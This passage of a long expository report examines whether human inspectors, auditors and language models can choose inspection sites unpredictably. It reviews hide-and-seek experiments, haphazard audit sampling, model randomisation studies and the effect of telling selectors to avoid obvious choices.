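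The reply is persuasive about coordination games, but it narrows the model's scope. Crawford accepts that a general theory would need to combine level-k thinking with team reasoning and perhaps other kinds of thinking, and that researchers don't yet know which games prompt which kind. He doubts that a general theory of salience is possible.

The two sides also disagree about how impressive the original fit was. Hargreaves Heap and his co-authors pointed out that some version of the model could account for seven of the eighteen possible patterns of choices by hiders and seekers. Crawford answered that no theory without iterated best responses can account for the observed pattern.

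Wolff's experiments are stronger evidence against Crawford and Iriberri's model because they test it on the game it was built for. Wolff measured the salience of the four boxes in nine ways. Some participants clicked on a box, some guessed where others had clicked, and some rated how conspicuous each box was, with or without hearing about hide-and-seek first. B was the most salient box on every measure, and the last A was never more salient than the central A. The model requires the end boxes to be the most salient and the central A the least.

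With the measured rankings, the model makes a wrong prediction at the first step. If the last A is the least salient box, level-1 hiders should use it and level-2 seekers should look there. In the original experiment, only 15 percent of hiders and 11 percent of seekers chose it. The model's mean squared error on the pooled data rises from about 0.0003 under the assumed ranking to at least 0.0068 under a measured one. Predicting 25 percent for every box gives an error of about 0.0097.

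If none of the nine tasks captures the starting point in a player's mind, as a defender of the model could argue, the only way to check that starting point would be to see whether the model fits. A good fit would then be much weaker evidence.

Wolff also tried to repair the model by assuming that players who are indifferent between boxes choose the more salient ones. The repaired model fitted hide-and-seek well even with measured salience, but it failed on a divergence game with the same four labels. Of 72 players, 40 percent chose the central A and 26 percent chose B, but the repaired model predicted 28 percent for A and 44 percent for B. The original model predicted that the two end boxes would be the most popular, but they were the least popular. A version that gave each player a personal starting point, based on what that player thought others would find salient, still wrongly predicted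 that B would be the most popular.

### Predictability without an explanation

These objections are about why people's choices are skewed, but the skew itself recurs in Israel, the United States and Germany. It appears among hiders, seekers and players in a divergence game, although the best strategy in all three roles is to choose at random. Wolff, in *Lucky Numbers in Simple Games*, suggests another cause, that people are drawn to the options they would bet on in a lottery. But an opponent who has seen enough past choices can exploit the skew without knowing its cause.

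The evidence is stronger for seekers than for hiders. In the German experiment, hiders split almost evenly between the central A and B, while half of the seekers opened the central A. Crawford reports that in comparable games run by Hargreaves Heap and his colleagues, seekers still preferred the counterpart of the central A, but hiders chose the ends somewhat more often. An inspector searching for a violation is a seeker, so the seekers' more consistent bias is the one that matters for audits.

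A proven explanation would still be useful to an audited party, because a firm could use it to predict which sites an inspector would neglect on a list that no inspector had ever chosen from. Without one, the firm needs records of earlier choices from similar lists. A person who selects sites without a randomiser is therefore hardest to predict when the list is new and the firm has few such records, and becomes easier to predict as selections accumulate.

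### Too much alternation

People also give themselves away through the order of their choices. When they make up a sequence of coin tosses, they usually switch between heads and tails too often and write too few long runs. They seem to expect a short sequence to look as balanced as a long one. Even the Wimbledon servers, whose win rates matched theory, switched the side they served to too often.

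*Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2011) studied repeated matching pennies. The player who tried to match had an advantage that equilibrium does not predict, so the seeker's advantage extends beyond a single choice among four boxes.

In an inspection programme, avoiding repeats means leaving recently inspected sites alone. The regulator with ten sites makes two inspections a year, and each site needs a 0.2 chance of a visit to be deterred. If its selector never picks the same site two years running, because she feels that would not look random, last year's two sites face no risk and the other eight each face 2/8, or 0.25. The average is still 0.2, but last year's two sites can each violate for the full gain of 1.

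A milder habit also does harm. If she only halves the chance of a repeat, last year's two sites face 0.1 each and the others 0.225. A violation at one of last year's sites is then worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The site's managers can exploit this without knowing anything about the regulator's list or about salience, because they remember their last inspection.

People who face a series of similar choices tend to vary their approach, which makes any one habit harder for an opponent to detect. They might avoid the ends for three rounds, for instance, and then choose the odd label. But this variation does not make the choices independent, and a selector who varies her choices on purpose may become even less likely to repeat one.

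### Haphazard sampling by auditors

In *haphazard sampling*, a financial auditor picks items such as invoices or stock without a randomiser. The auditor tries to ignore their size, shape and location, to imitate a draw in which every item has the same chance. The statisticians Deming and Arkin warned in the 1950s that such samples could contain unintended biases.

Auditors have often used this method or similar ones. The accounting researchers Gilbertson and Herron cite a survey from 2000 of practitioners in accounting firms, public companies and government offices, in which 85 percent of recent sampling applications were nonstatistical. But they also cite an earlier study of three large accounting firms whose auditors often used statistical methods to select items. Both studies are more than two decades old, and software may have changed the practice since.

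Some experts recommended that auditors who sample haphazardly compensate by taking up to twice as many items. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested this advice with 142 participants in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population*. As they explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001), the participants were final-year accounting students who picked samples from a simulated set of inventory bins and a simulated set of vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced which ones the students picked, and larger samples had much the same composition as smaller ones.

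A larger sample would not fix the problem. Suppose an auditor picks 50 vouchers out of 1,000. A random draw would give each voucher a 5 percent chance of selection, but the auditor's habits might give a small voucher in an awkward place only a 1 percent chance. If the auditor picks 100 vouchers with the same habits, that chance rises to about 2 percent, which is still less than half of what a random draw of 50 would give.

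The bias seems to come from how people look at things and the effort of reaching them, not from conscious preference, so it would favour items that catch the eye or are easy to reach. Hall and his co-authors suspected that it would also affect choices from a printed list. *Haphazard sampling* (Hall, Higson and colleagues, 2012) later reported selection biases that arise from the properties of such lists.

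The hiders in the box experiments had to accept the labels they were given. A dishonest employee may have more control, because staff who keep records often decide where to file a voucher and how to lay out a list. If auditors tend to overlook items in certain places, the employee can put a false voucher there. She only needs to know where the auditor rarely looks, not exactly which items the auditor will select.

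### From students to inspectors

Most of this evidence comes from students, and the box experiments record first attempts at an unfamiliar game. Experienced inspectors might do better, though they get little feedback to learn from. Hall and his co-authors still found a bias in a task much closer to real audit work, but their participants were not yet practising auditors.

Inspectors also know something about the sites they choose between, so past violations, complaints and driving distance probably influence them more than a site's name or its position on a list. This makes the percentages from the box experiments a poor forecast of real inspections. Knowing about the sites doesn't make inspectors harder to predict, because a firm can often work out which of its sites have had complaints and which are a long drive away.

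The percentages also describe groups of people who mostly chose once each. If 45 percent of seekers open the central A, some seekers might always open it and others never. A firm that gets a different inspector each year faces roughly the group's odds, but a firm that always gets the same inspector can learn her habits, which may be much more predictable than the group's. A level-2 seeker in Crawford and Iriberri's model, for example, always opens the central A, so a hider who recognised her could safely use any other box.

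Finally, an inspectorate may choose from hundreds of sites instead of four boxes. A longer list makes the next visit harder to guess, but it also gives the selector more sites to overlook.

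## Whether language models can choose at random

Researchers have found that language models asked to choose at random are at least as predictable as people in several tasks, even though models produce text by drawing words at random. An inspectorate might ask a model to pick its sites to avoid human habits, because a model doesn't have to travel to the sites and has no information about last year's visits unless somebody supplies it.

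### Why sampling does not make choices uniform

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token using those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities. Raising it makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

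A language model picks its output at random, but the probabilities come from training. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.97 when a user asks for one of four letters, it will return B 97 percent of the time. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities for models that had to pick a digit from 0 to 9. One reasoning model, OLMo3-7B-Think, gave a single digit a probability of 69 percent, while its base version gave each digit between 6 and 14 percent. The two versions differ in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, and Gu and colleagues suggest that this stage may make the bias much worse.

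A model that reasons before it answers may also select an option during its reasoning, in which case randomly sampling the final token does not change the choice.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. In tests without reasoning, Foster found that it moved the probability of choosing each of two options towards one half, even when that wasn't the correct probability. Gu and colleagues raised it as high as 10, but the answers still failed statistical tests of randomness, and a growing share of them were unusable.

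### Working out the odds and then ignoring them

In Foster's matching game, one player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Top matches Left, and Bottom matches Right. Row wants to match, like an inspector looking for a violation. In units of a base prize, Row earns *k* for a match on Top, 2 for a match on Bottom and 1 for a mismatch. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match.

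If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects *qk* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when *q* = 1/*k*, so Column should play Left less often as *k* rises. Column's prizes do not depend on *k*, so Row should play Top half the time, however large *k* is.

Foster tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), whose parameters anyone can download. Foster started a new conversation for each decision. The prompt listed the prizes but did not mention randomising.

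With *k* at 8, the reasoning models playing Row chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. People in the original experiment, by the economists Goeree and Holt, chose it 96 percent of the time. An inspector who behaved like this would nearly always visit the site where a finding earned her more credit, and a company could break the rules at the other site with almost no risk of being caught. Multiplying all the stated prizes by ten changed no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points.

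With *k* at 2, the two actions are equally attractive, and every model playing Row chose whichever action was listed first in more than 96 percent of its replies. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so each model still chose Top about half of the time overall, which looks like successful mixing. If an inspectorate used one of these models to choose between two equally attractive sites and always listed them in the same order, it would send its inspector to the same site nearly every time.

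Foster read 68 replies in full, including 16 from Gemma 4, 12 from Qwen3.8 and 20 from Haiku as Column. In all 48 of these, the model calculated the equilibrium odds, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. The mistake is to assume that a single decision must have a best answer. An opponent who can follow the same argument can predict the choice.

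Some models did vary their choices as Column. Haiku played Left in 19 percent of replies when *k* was 4 and 17 percent when it was 8, fairly close to the correct 25 and 12.5 percent. But its replies do not describe a random draw. When Haiku chose Right, it mostly cited Right's larger weight in the equilibrium, and when it chose Left, it cited the higher joint earnings. Its choice varied with the argument it happened to follow, and nothing makes it follow each argument with the correct probability.

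Gemini's replies resembled the level-k reasoning that Crawford and Iriberri proposed for people. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, like a level-1 player. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize and always chose Right, like a level-2 player. The two predictions contradict each other. Some replies named Goeree and Holt, so the experiment was probably in Gemini's training data, but Gemini still did not randomise.

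### Failing to carry out stated odds

The models did no better in Foster's other task, which told them the odds for each letter, from 1 to 99 percent. With reasoning, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter in all 960 decisions where the odds were unequal, and Luna did so in all but 6. Drawing at the stated odds would have produced the less likely letter about 166 times. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

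A regulator might instruct a model to select a site for inspection with probability 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2 in the ten-site example. In 120 replies, Haiku never chose the letter with a stated probability of 0.25. If the model selecting sites behaved the same way, the site would never be inspected, even though the regulator's instructions were correct.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same pattern in eight earlier models. When asked to answer "1" with a probability of 49 percent, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and their answers flipped to "1" once the requested probability passed 50 percent. The failure also occurred in a gene-sequencing problem where the best policy was to answer A 40 percent of the time. All five models tested worked out this policy and then almost always answered B.

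Gu and colleagues ran the test closest to an inspection. They put the model in charge of security for four servers and told it to inspect one, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker who adapts could not exploit the choice. They sent this prompt 1,024 times to each of three Gemini models. An attacker who knew how often a model chose each server would attack the one it inspected least. That attack would succeed 75 percent of the time against a fair draw, but 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the time against the models.

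The least inspected server therefore had between a 0.1 and a 3.4 percent chance of inspection, instead of 25 percent. With the stakes of the ten-site example, a violation there would be worth between 0.83 and 0.995. By comparison, human seekers in the original hide-and-seek experiment chose their least searched box 11 percent of the time.

### Showing the model its earlier choices

A model that makes each decision in a new conversation cannot detect that it always picks the same option. Foster therefore had the models make ten decisions in a row, with a record of their previous choices in the prompt. When the odds were even, the record brought five of the six models close to an even split. But these models switched options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. People also alternate too often, but an opponent would find the models'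 sequences far easier to predict.

The counts were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so anyone who had seen the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth. When the prompt gave one letter a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent draws would have done so in about 12. For an audited party, such regular counts have the same effect as a fixed number of inspections a year.

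When the odds were unequal, the commercial models kept choosing the likelier letter rather than filling quotas. Haiku departed from that letter in only 5 of 960 decisions.

Asking for many choices at once has similar drawbacks. Yang and Zhang found that when a model gave several answers in one reply, the first was as skewed as a single answer would be, and the later ones compensated for it. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro came reasonably close to a uniform distribution over ten digits when it could see all its earlier answers, though it tended to avoid digits it had recently chosen. When the researchers asked for 1,024 values in a single reply, some of the sequences repeated every ten values.

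### Giving the model a randomiser

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. In the table, the error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the model chose the letter. The opponent's gain measures how exploitable the model was in the matching game, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Foster estimated this gain by using half of the replies to each prompt to pick the opponent's action, then scoring that action against the other half.

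| | Error without tool (points) | Error with tool (points) | Opponent's gain without tool (%) | Opponent's gain with tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.63 | 0.94 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.37 | 1.37 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 56.2 | 13.7 |

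The tool almost completely fixed the task with stated odds. Because the samples were limited, even perfect draws would show an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others. The models used the tool in nearly every decision and almost always converted the number into a letter correctly. They rarely asked for a second number, so there is little sign that they redrew until they got a result they preferred.

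In the matching game, an opponent could still exploit four of the six models, gaining about 4 to 14 percent. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 percent of decisions when the two actions were equally attractive, but in only 7 percent when one had a larger prize. Gemini's use of the tool fell from 100 to 38 percent of decisions as the prize rose. Nemotron kept using the tool but with the wrong odds. As Column, it played Left 31 percent of the time instead of the correct 12.5 percent.

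The gains against Haiku and Luna were not distinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, because Foster collected only ten replies per prompt from the commercial models. The confidence interval for Luna includes a gain of 9 percent.

Foster concludes that when the right odds are known, prescribing them and supplying the randomiser is more direct than letting the model choose its own strategy. If a regulator did this, a short computer program could do almost all of the model's work.

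### Code, seeds and emulated generators

Ordinary random number software is much better than language models at choosing at random. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 problems that each called for a random sample, and tested whether a model's 100 answers to each problem could plausibly have come from the right distribution. A standard Python generator passed on every problem. The best model passed on 33 percent of them, GPT-5.4 on 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5 percent.

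One group of problems asked for a random shuffle of a list of up to five items, which resembles putting a few sites in random order. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of these, while several much smaller models passed about 37 percent, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at random selection. A short trial would not reveal this weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98 percent of all the problems when the test used only two answers to each.

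A model that can write and run code has access to a standard random number generator, but Gu and colleagues found that this method can fail too. The Gemini models wrote code that called the usual random function, yet it kept returning the same few results, probably because the environment that ran the code reset the generator's *seed*, the starting number from which it computes its whole sequence, to the same value each time. Anyone who reviewed the code would have seen a proper call to a random function, and an audited party with access to the same environment might have been able to reproduce the result.

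The results improved when the prompt also told the models to set the seed from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction reliably, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes did not. Requests sent at almost the same moment could still produce biased results.

Gu and colleagues also had models work through a random number generator's arithmetic in text, without running code. Given the generator's code and a seed, Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 percent, but the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was correct only 21.3 percent of the time. The seed has to come from outside the model, because when the models chose their own seeds, they favoured some over others and the bias returned.

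Most models could convert a random number supplied to them into a choice from a list. For example, given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and picked the colour whose part contained the number. Models with 4 billion or more parameters did this well enough to pass a test of uniformity. An official could therefore roll dice and have a model look up the corresponding site, but the unpredictability would come from the dice.

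### Models that make the same choices

A biased selector is more dangerous if other models share its biases. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues studied this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), using 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In those experiments, as in the work by Mehta and her co-authors, some people were told just to pick an answer and others to try to match a partner. Aharon and colleagues gave the same instructions to seven open-weight models and shuffled the order of the answers.

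When told only to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. As in the experiments on people, this task is closer to audit selection than matching a partner is. When told to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, people used several kinds of cue, some of them cultural, while the models tended to choose options that were central in some way. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models did about as well as people.

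More reasoning did not help the models find the human focal points. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose whichever option came first in the shuffled list. A company that wants to predict a model's choices would therefore do better to ask a model than to rely on what its own staff find obvious.

Parikh (2026) found such preferences across many categories in *The One-Word Census*, which ran 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each on 105 models. The answer that the models gave most often made up at least 80 percent of all answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58 percent in the median category. The models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

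The 87 models from major laboratories were at least as concentrated in their answers as the whole group, so small or unusual models did not cause this agreement. The models were also not just repeating common words, since their most popular answer was the most commonly used word among the answers in only 14 categories. They were more concentrated than people in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

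These prompts did not ask for a random choice, and naming an obvious tree is a sensible reply. The census therefore cannot show how often two models would pick the same factory from a list. Agreement also varied widely between categories, and honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23 percent of the answers. But nearly half of the replies to the single-word prompt were the same, even though it had no obvious answer.

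### Forecasting a selection with another copy of the model

An audited party can study a language model's habits more easily than an official's, which are hard to study without records of past inspections. It can often use the same model as the regulator, write the prompt that the regulator probably used, add the list of sites, submit it many times and count how often the model picks each site.

In Foster's data, two copies of a reasoning model that received the same prompt as Row, without the randomiser, chose the same action in at least 83 percent of pairs in every game, except for Gemini when *k* was 4. In equilibrium they would agree half of the time. With the randomiser, agreement fell to about half for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but copies of Gemma 4, which seldom used it when the prizes were unequal, still agreed in at least 93 percent of pairs.

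The opponent's gains in the table come from a forecast of this kind. Against the commercial models, the opponent saw only five replies to each prompt before it chose an action. When the model had no randomiser, those replies were enough for the opponent to earn 16 to 26 percent more than in equilibrium.

An attacker can also find a neglected site with few requests. In the server test, the two worst models inspected one server about once in a thousand requests. If an attacker sent the same prompt a hundred times, that server would probably never come up, whereas a fair selector would name it about 25 times.

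The forecast depends on knowing the prompt, because small changes can reverse a model's choice. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models to simulate a coin toss in four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but usually heads in French. A regulator that kept its wording and list order secret would therefore have some protection. That protection would be fragile, because many regulators use a standard order such as licence number, and a company could try many plausible prompts and look for sites that rarely come up in any of them.

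It is less clear whether a company could forecast one model's choices by querying another. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed more than models from different families. Parikh split the panel into models from major laboratories and the rest, and the most common answer was the same in both groups for 82 of 96 categories. Both results suggest that querying a similar model would help somewhat, but neither study tested this on a list of sites. If several regulators adopted the same model, a company would not need a substitute, and what it learned from one regulator could help it forecast the others' selections.

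### Longer lists and real sites

Most of these tests offered between two and ten options, but an inspectorate may have to choose among hundreds. Zheng and colleagues report that models did better with far more options. When they asked seven models for a random four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possibilities, most scored above 0.87 on an index where 1 means perfectly uniform and 0 means always the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below 0.27 and kept repeating the same PIN.

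The high scores are hard to interpret. The index divides the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, by the highest possible entropy for the number of options. Each model gave only 50 answers per prompt, so with 10,000 options the index could not exceed ln 50 / ln 10,000, or about 0.42. The reported scores must therefore come from some other calculation, perhaps one that treated each digit separately. Fifty answers are also too few to show which of the 10,000 options a model rarely or never chooses.

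A longer list would also give less protection than it seems to, because a company only needs to know about its own sites. Suppose a regulator has a model choose 100 of 500 sites each year, so that each site has a 0.2 chance of selection on average. A company could run the same prompt 20 times and check whether its site ever appeared. With fair draws, the site would be missing from all 20 selections only about 1 percent of the time, so a company whose site never appeared would have good reason to think the model rarely or never selects it.

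None of these studies had a model choose real sites or let a real company try to predict the choice. A regulator's prompt would probably also include complaints, past violations and risk scores, which the letters and servers in these experiments did not have. Foster's results suggest that this information could concentrate a model's choices on fewer sites, though it might instead spread them over more. The models in that study chose the larger prize almost every time, and a model given inspection records could similarly keep choosing the sites with the worst history. Companies know their own history, so those with a clean record would expect not to be inspected.

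## Whether telling the selector to avoid obvious choices helps

If selectors without a randomiser favour options that stand out, a regulator could tell them not to. It could ask its inspector or language model to avoid the first site on the list, the site with the odd name, and any other site the company would guess.

People disagree about whether telling selectors to avoid obvious choices makes their choices harder to predict. Some argue that it does, because selectors habitually favour a few options, and ruling those out spreads their choices across the much larger remainder. Others argue that selectors share everyone else's ideas about what is obvious, so their choices move to a second obvious set, which an opponent who knows about the instruction can find by the same reasoning.

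### What an avoidance rule does to the odds

Suppose the regulator with ten sites and two inspections relies on an inspector's habits. Two of the sites stand out, and she visits each of them with probability 0.6 and each of the other eight with probability 0.1. Deterrence requires a probability of at least 0.2, so the eight sites are not deterred, and a violation at one of them has an expected payoff of (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 4) = 0.5.

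The regulator now tells her to avoid the two conspicuous sites. If she spreads her visits evenly over the other eight, each has a 0.25 probability of being inspected, and a violation there loses 0.25 on average. But the two conspicuous sites face no inspections, so a violation at either gains the full 1.

The instruction does some good until the companies notice which sites the inspector is visiting. Companies running the eight neglected sites still expect few visits and go on violating, and the inspector catches them two and a half times as often as before. Those running the conspicuous sites still expect her and comply.

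Once companies know the rule for avoiding obvious choices, at least one can gain from it unless the inspector's choices happen to match the equilibrium odds. The inspection probabilities for the ten sites always add up to 2, so if one site's probability is above 0.2, another's must be below it.

She could give every site the same odds by following her habits in a third of years and the rule in the rest. Each conspicuous site would then face a 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 chance of inspection, and each of the others 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.2. But she would need to know her own habits exactly, and she would have to pick the years at random so that nobody could tell which kind of year it was. If she used dice to pick the years, she might as well use them to choose the sites directly.

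### Why so many people say seven

Trying to avoid an obvious answer may lead people to a very common one. In *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, Kubovy and Psotka (1976) asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how language models choose numbers, reports that 28.4 percent of the 1,770 people in that study and three earlier ones chose 7, compared with the 10 percent expected if every digit were equally popular.

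Kubovy and Psotka argued that people choose a digit deliberately, because they want their answer to look spontaneous. They suggested how this could lead to 7. The digits 0 and 1 are endpoints, and 5 is arguably the midpoint. The even digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 belong to one familiar group, and 3, 6 and 9 belong to another, which leaves only 7. Each step removes digits that might seem too ordinary, and everyone who takes the same steps arrives at 7.

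When Kubovy and Psotka asked 166 people for a number from 20 to 29, 27.7 percent chose 27. When the range was 70 to 79, only 15.5 percent of 139 people chose 77, which Kubovy and Psotka thought looked trite and obvious. The preference for 7 also weakened when the range was 6 to 15, with only 17 percent choosing it, according to Leslie in *Catch-up service*. The appeal of 7 therefore depends partly on the other numbers in the range, so its reputation as a lucky number can't fully explain its popularity. *A short note on number preference* argues that the cultural and cognitive explanations are compatible.

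Kubovy and Psotka offered their list of eliminations as a conjecture and inferred the motive behind them. Nobody had told the passers-by to avoid obvious numbers or warned them that someone would try to guess. The results fit the pessimistic argument well but don't test it directly.

### Lottery players and hiders

Lottery players have a financial reason to avoid popular numbers, because winners share the jackpot. Yet 205 people shared a German jackpot on 18 June 1977 after all betting on the previous week's winning numbers in the Dutch lottery. Wolff, in *The Lottery Player's Fallacy*, argues that people in strategic games make the same mistake.

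Wolff asked 140 people to bet on one of four boxes before a die roll selected the winning one. Every box was equally likely to win, and there was no opponent. When the labels were A, B, A and A, 41 percent bet on the central A and 33 percent on B. Wolff then compared bets like these with choices in hide-and-seek, using eight sets of labels. The bettors' favourite box was also the hiders' favourite in 94 percent of the comparisons, and the same was true of seekers.

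He argues that people start by thinking about their opponent, find no reason to prefer any box, and then choose as if they were betting in a lottery, forgetting that the opponent may be doing the same. In his tests, a simple model that mixed such bettors with people who choose uniformly predicted new games better than any version of level-k reasoning. But it was only slightly more accurate than a model in which everyone chooses uniformly, with a mean squared error of 0.0065 compared with 0.0071.

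Having an opponent made people somewhat less predictable. Among 339 hiders from several experiments with the same A, B, A, A labels, 33 percent chose the central A, compared with 41 percent of bettors. A fair draw would give 25 percent, so wanting to stay hidden removed about half of the excess.

In another task, 58 people were told they would win the larger prize if a die roll did *not* select their box. All four boxes were again equally good, but 53 percent chose B. Trying to avoid the selected box moved the most popular answer from the central A to B and made people agree with each other more than the bettors did. This is the clearest human example of a second obvious set, although the group was small and a die cannot exploit a pattern.

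### Rewarding people and models for being different

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much an incentive to avoid other people's answers changes what people and language models choose. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a colour" or "name a month", under three conditions. The picking and coordination conditions followed the experiment by Mehta and her co-authors, and the divergence condition rewarded participants for answering differently from another participant.

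The participants were 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. Each model answered every question 50 times per condition. People could earn a bonus of one dollar, while the models only read that they would receive a reward. The table shows the agreement rate, the chance that two independent participants gave the same answer.

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
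| People | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The incentive to differ helped, cutting agreement between copies of a model by more than half, from 58 to 27 percent. But it cut agreement between people by three quarters, from a much lower starting rate. Copies with the incentive still agreed about twice as often as people without it.

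Models varied widely around this average. Gemma 3 27B's agreement rate was 92 percent in the picking condition and 93 percent in the divergence condition, so the incentive made no difference. The rate fell from 89 to 26 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 65 to 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models were better at diverging than other models. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, and newer models may do better.

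The agreement rate also limits the guess probability. An opponent who guesses by giving the same prompt to a copy of the model will be right 27 percent of the time on average, so the best guess must be right at least that often. The best guess is the model's most common answer. The chance that two copies both give that answer is the square of the chance that one does, and it cannot exceed the agreement rate. The guess probability therefore cannot exceed the square root of the agreement rate. For a model trying to differ, this puts the average guess probability between 27 and 52 percent, even though most of the questions had dozens of valid answers.

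### Where the choices went

The most common answers show that some choices moved to a second obvious set. When the models just picked a colour, 77.5 percent of their answers were blue. In the divergence condition, the most common answer was teal, at 26.5 percent. The top colour's share was much smaller, as the optimistic argument predicts, but an opponent could still guess teal with some success.

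When the models chose a month, the incentive made their top answer more common. January led the picking condition with 22.8 percent of answers, and September led the divergence condition with 29.8 percent. A fair draw would give each month 8.3 percent. In the divergence condition, the seven months outside the top five, including January, together received 27.4 percent of the answers, an average of less than 4 percent each. If an inspectorate chose the month of its visit in this way, a company could break the rules in January with less than its usual risk.

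People also had second choices in common. The month they chose most often was April when picking (12.4 percent) and February when they were supposed to differ (16.7 percent). Asked for a character trait, 18.1 percent said honesty when picking and 20.2 percent when they were supposed to differ.

The models' written reasoning helps explain these results. In the divergence condition, the models mostly discussed obscure options and seldom mentioned choosing at random. Picking an obscure option is sensible for one player facing a naive opponent, but two copies of a model that look for an obscure city tend to find the same one. Ulaanbaatar and Kyoto each made up 16.6 percent of the models' answers.

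Ballestero and colleagues also told the models that the other player was an identical copy. The models then wrote more about randomising, but their agreement rate barely changed on average. Models without reasoning did improve substantially. They had done worst before, so they had the most room to improve.

### Temperature, mixed models and long lists

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem here either. Ballestero and colleagues tested ten models at the lowest and highest available temperatures. The lowest raised agreement in all three conditions. The highest reduced it, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people were still better at diverging than the models.

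Using two different models cut agreement in the divergence condition from 27 to 9 percent, but this doesn't show that either model would be unpredictable to an inspected company. Two models can disagree because one always says teal and the other always says chartreuse, and a company that knew which one the regulator used could then predict its choice perfectly. The 3.5 percent rate for people has the same weakness, since any one person's answer may still be easy to foresee even if different people rarely agree.

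A regulator could still benefit from having several models if it chose between them at random, but it would need a randomiser to do so. If companies knew the models, they could also work out the combined odds of selection and look for a site that none of the models is likely to select.

Giving the models different personas helped less. Ballestero and colleagues built 50 personas from the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of their human participants. Copies of a model behaved more like people when given these personas, but they still agreed significantly more often than people did in the divergence condition. Across all pairs of models, the personas did not improve divergence.

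The most effective instruction told the models to list 100 valid answers, or all of them if there were fewer, and then choose one uniformly at random. It did not tell them to avoid any answers. Copies of the same model agreed 12 percent of the time and different models 4 percent. Fair draws from complete, identical lists would have agreed about 2 percent of the time, because most questions had 100 options but those about letters and months had only 26 and 12. The models were therefore still drawing unevenly or writing lists that favoured some answers.

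The models could name plenty of alternatives when asked, so a lack of ideas does not explain why they repeated each other. Listing the options brought up answers they would otherwise have missed. An inspectorate already has a complete list of its sites, though, so it would gain less from this and would mainly need a better way to draw from the list.

### What models avoid without being told to

Some models already avoid numbers that don't look random, even when nobody asks them to. Ansari simply asked open-weight models for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit. He calculated the probability each model assigned to every integer instead of collecting answers, so the results contain no sampling error. He compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions.

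In all 15 pairs that gave usable answers, the tuned model's choices were less uniform than its base version's. Tuned models almost never returned the first or last number in the range. The base models tested returned them at 30 to 60 percent of the average rate for the other numbers.

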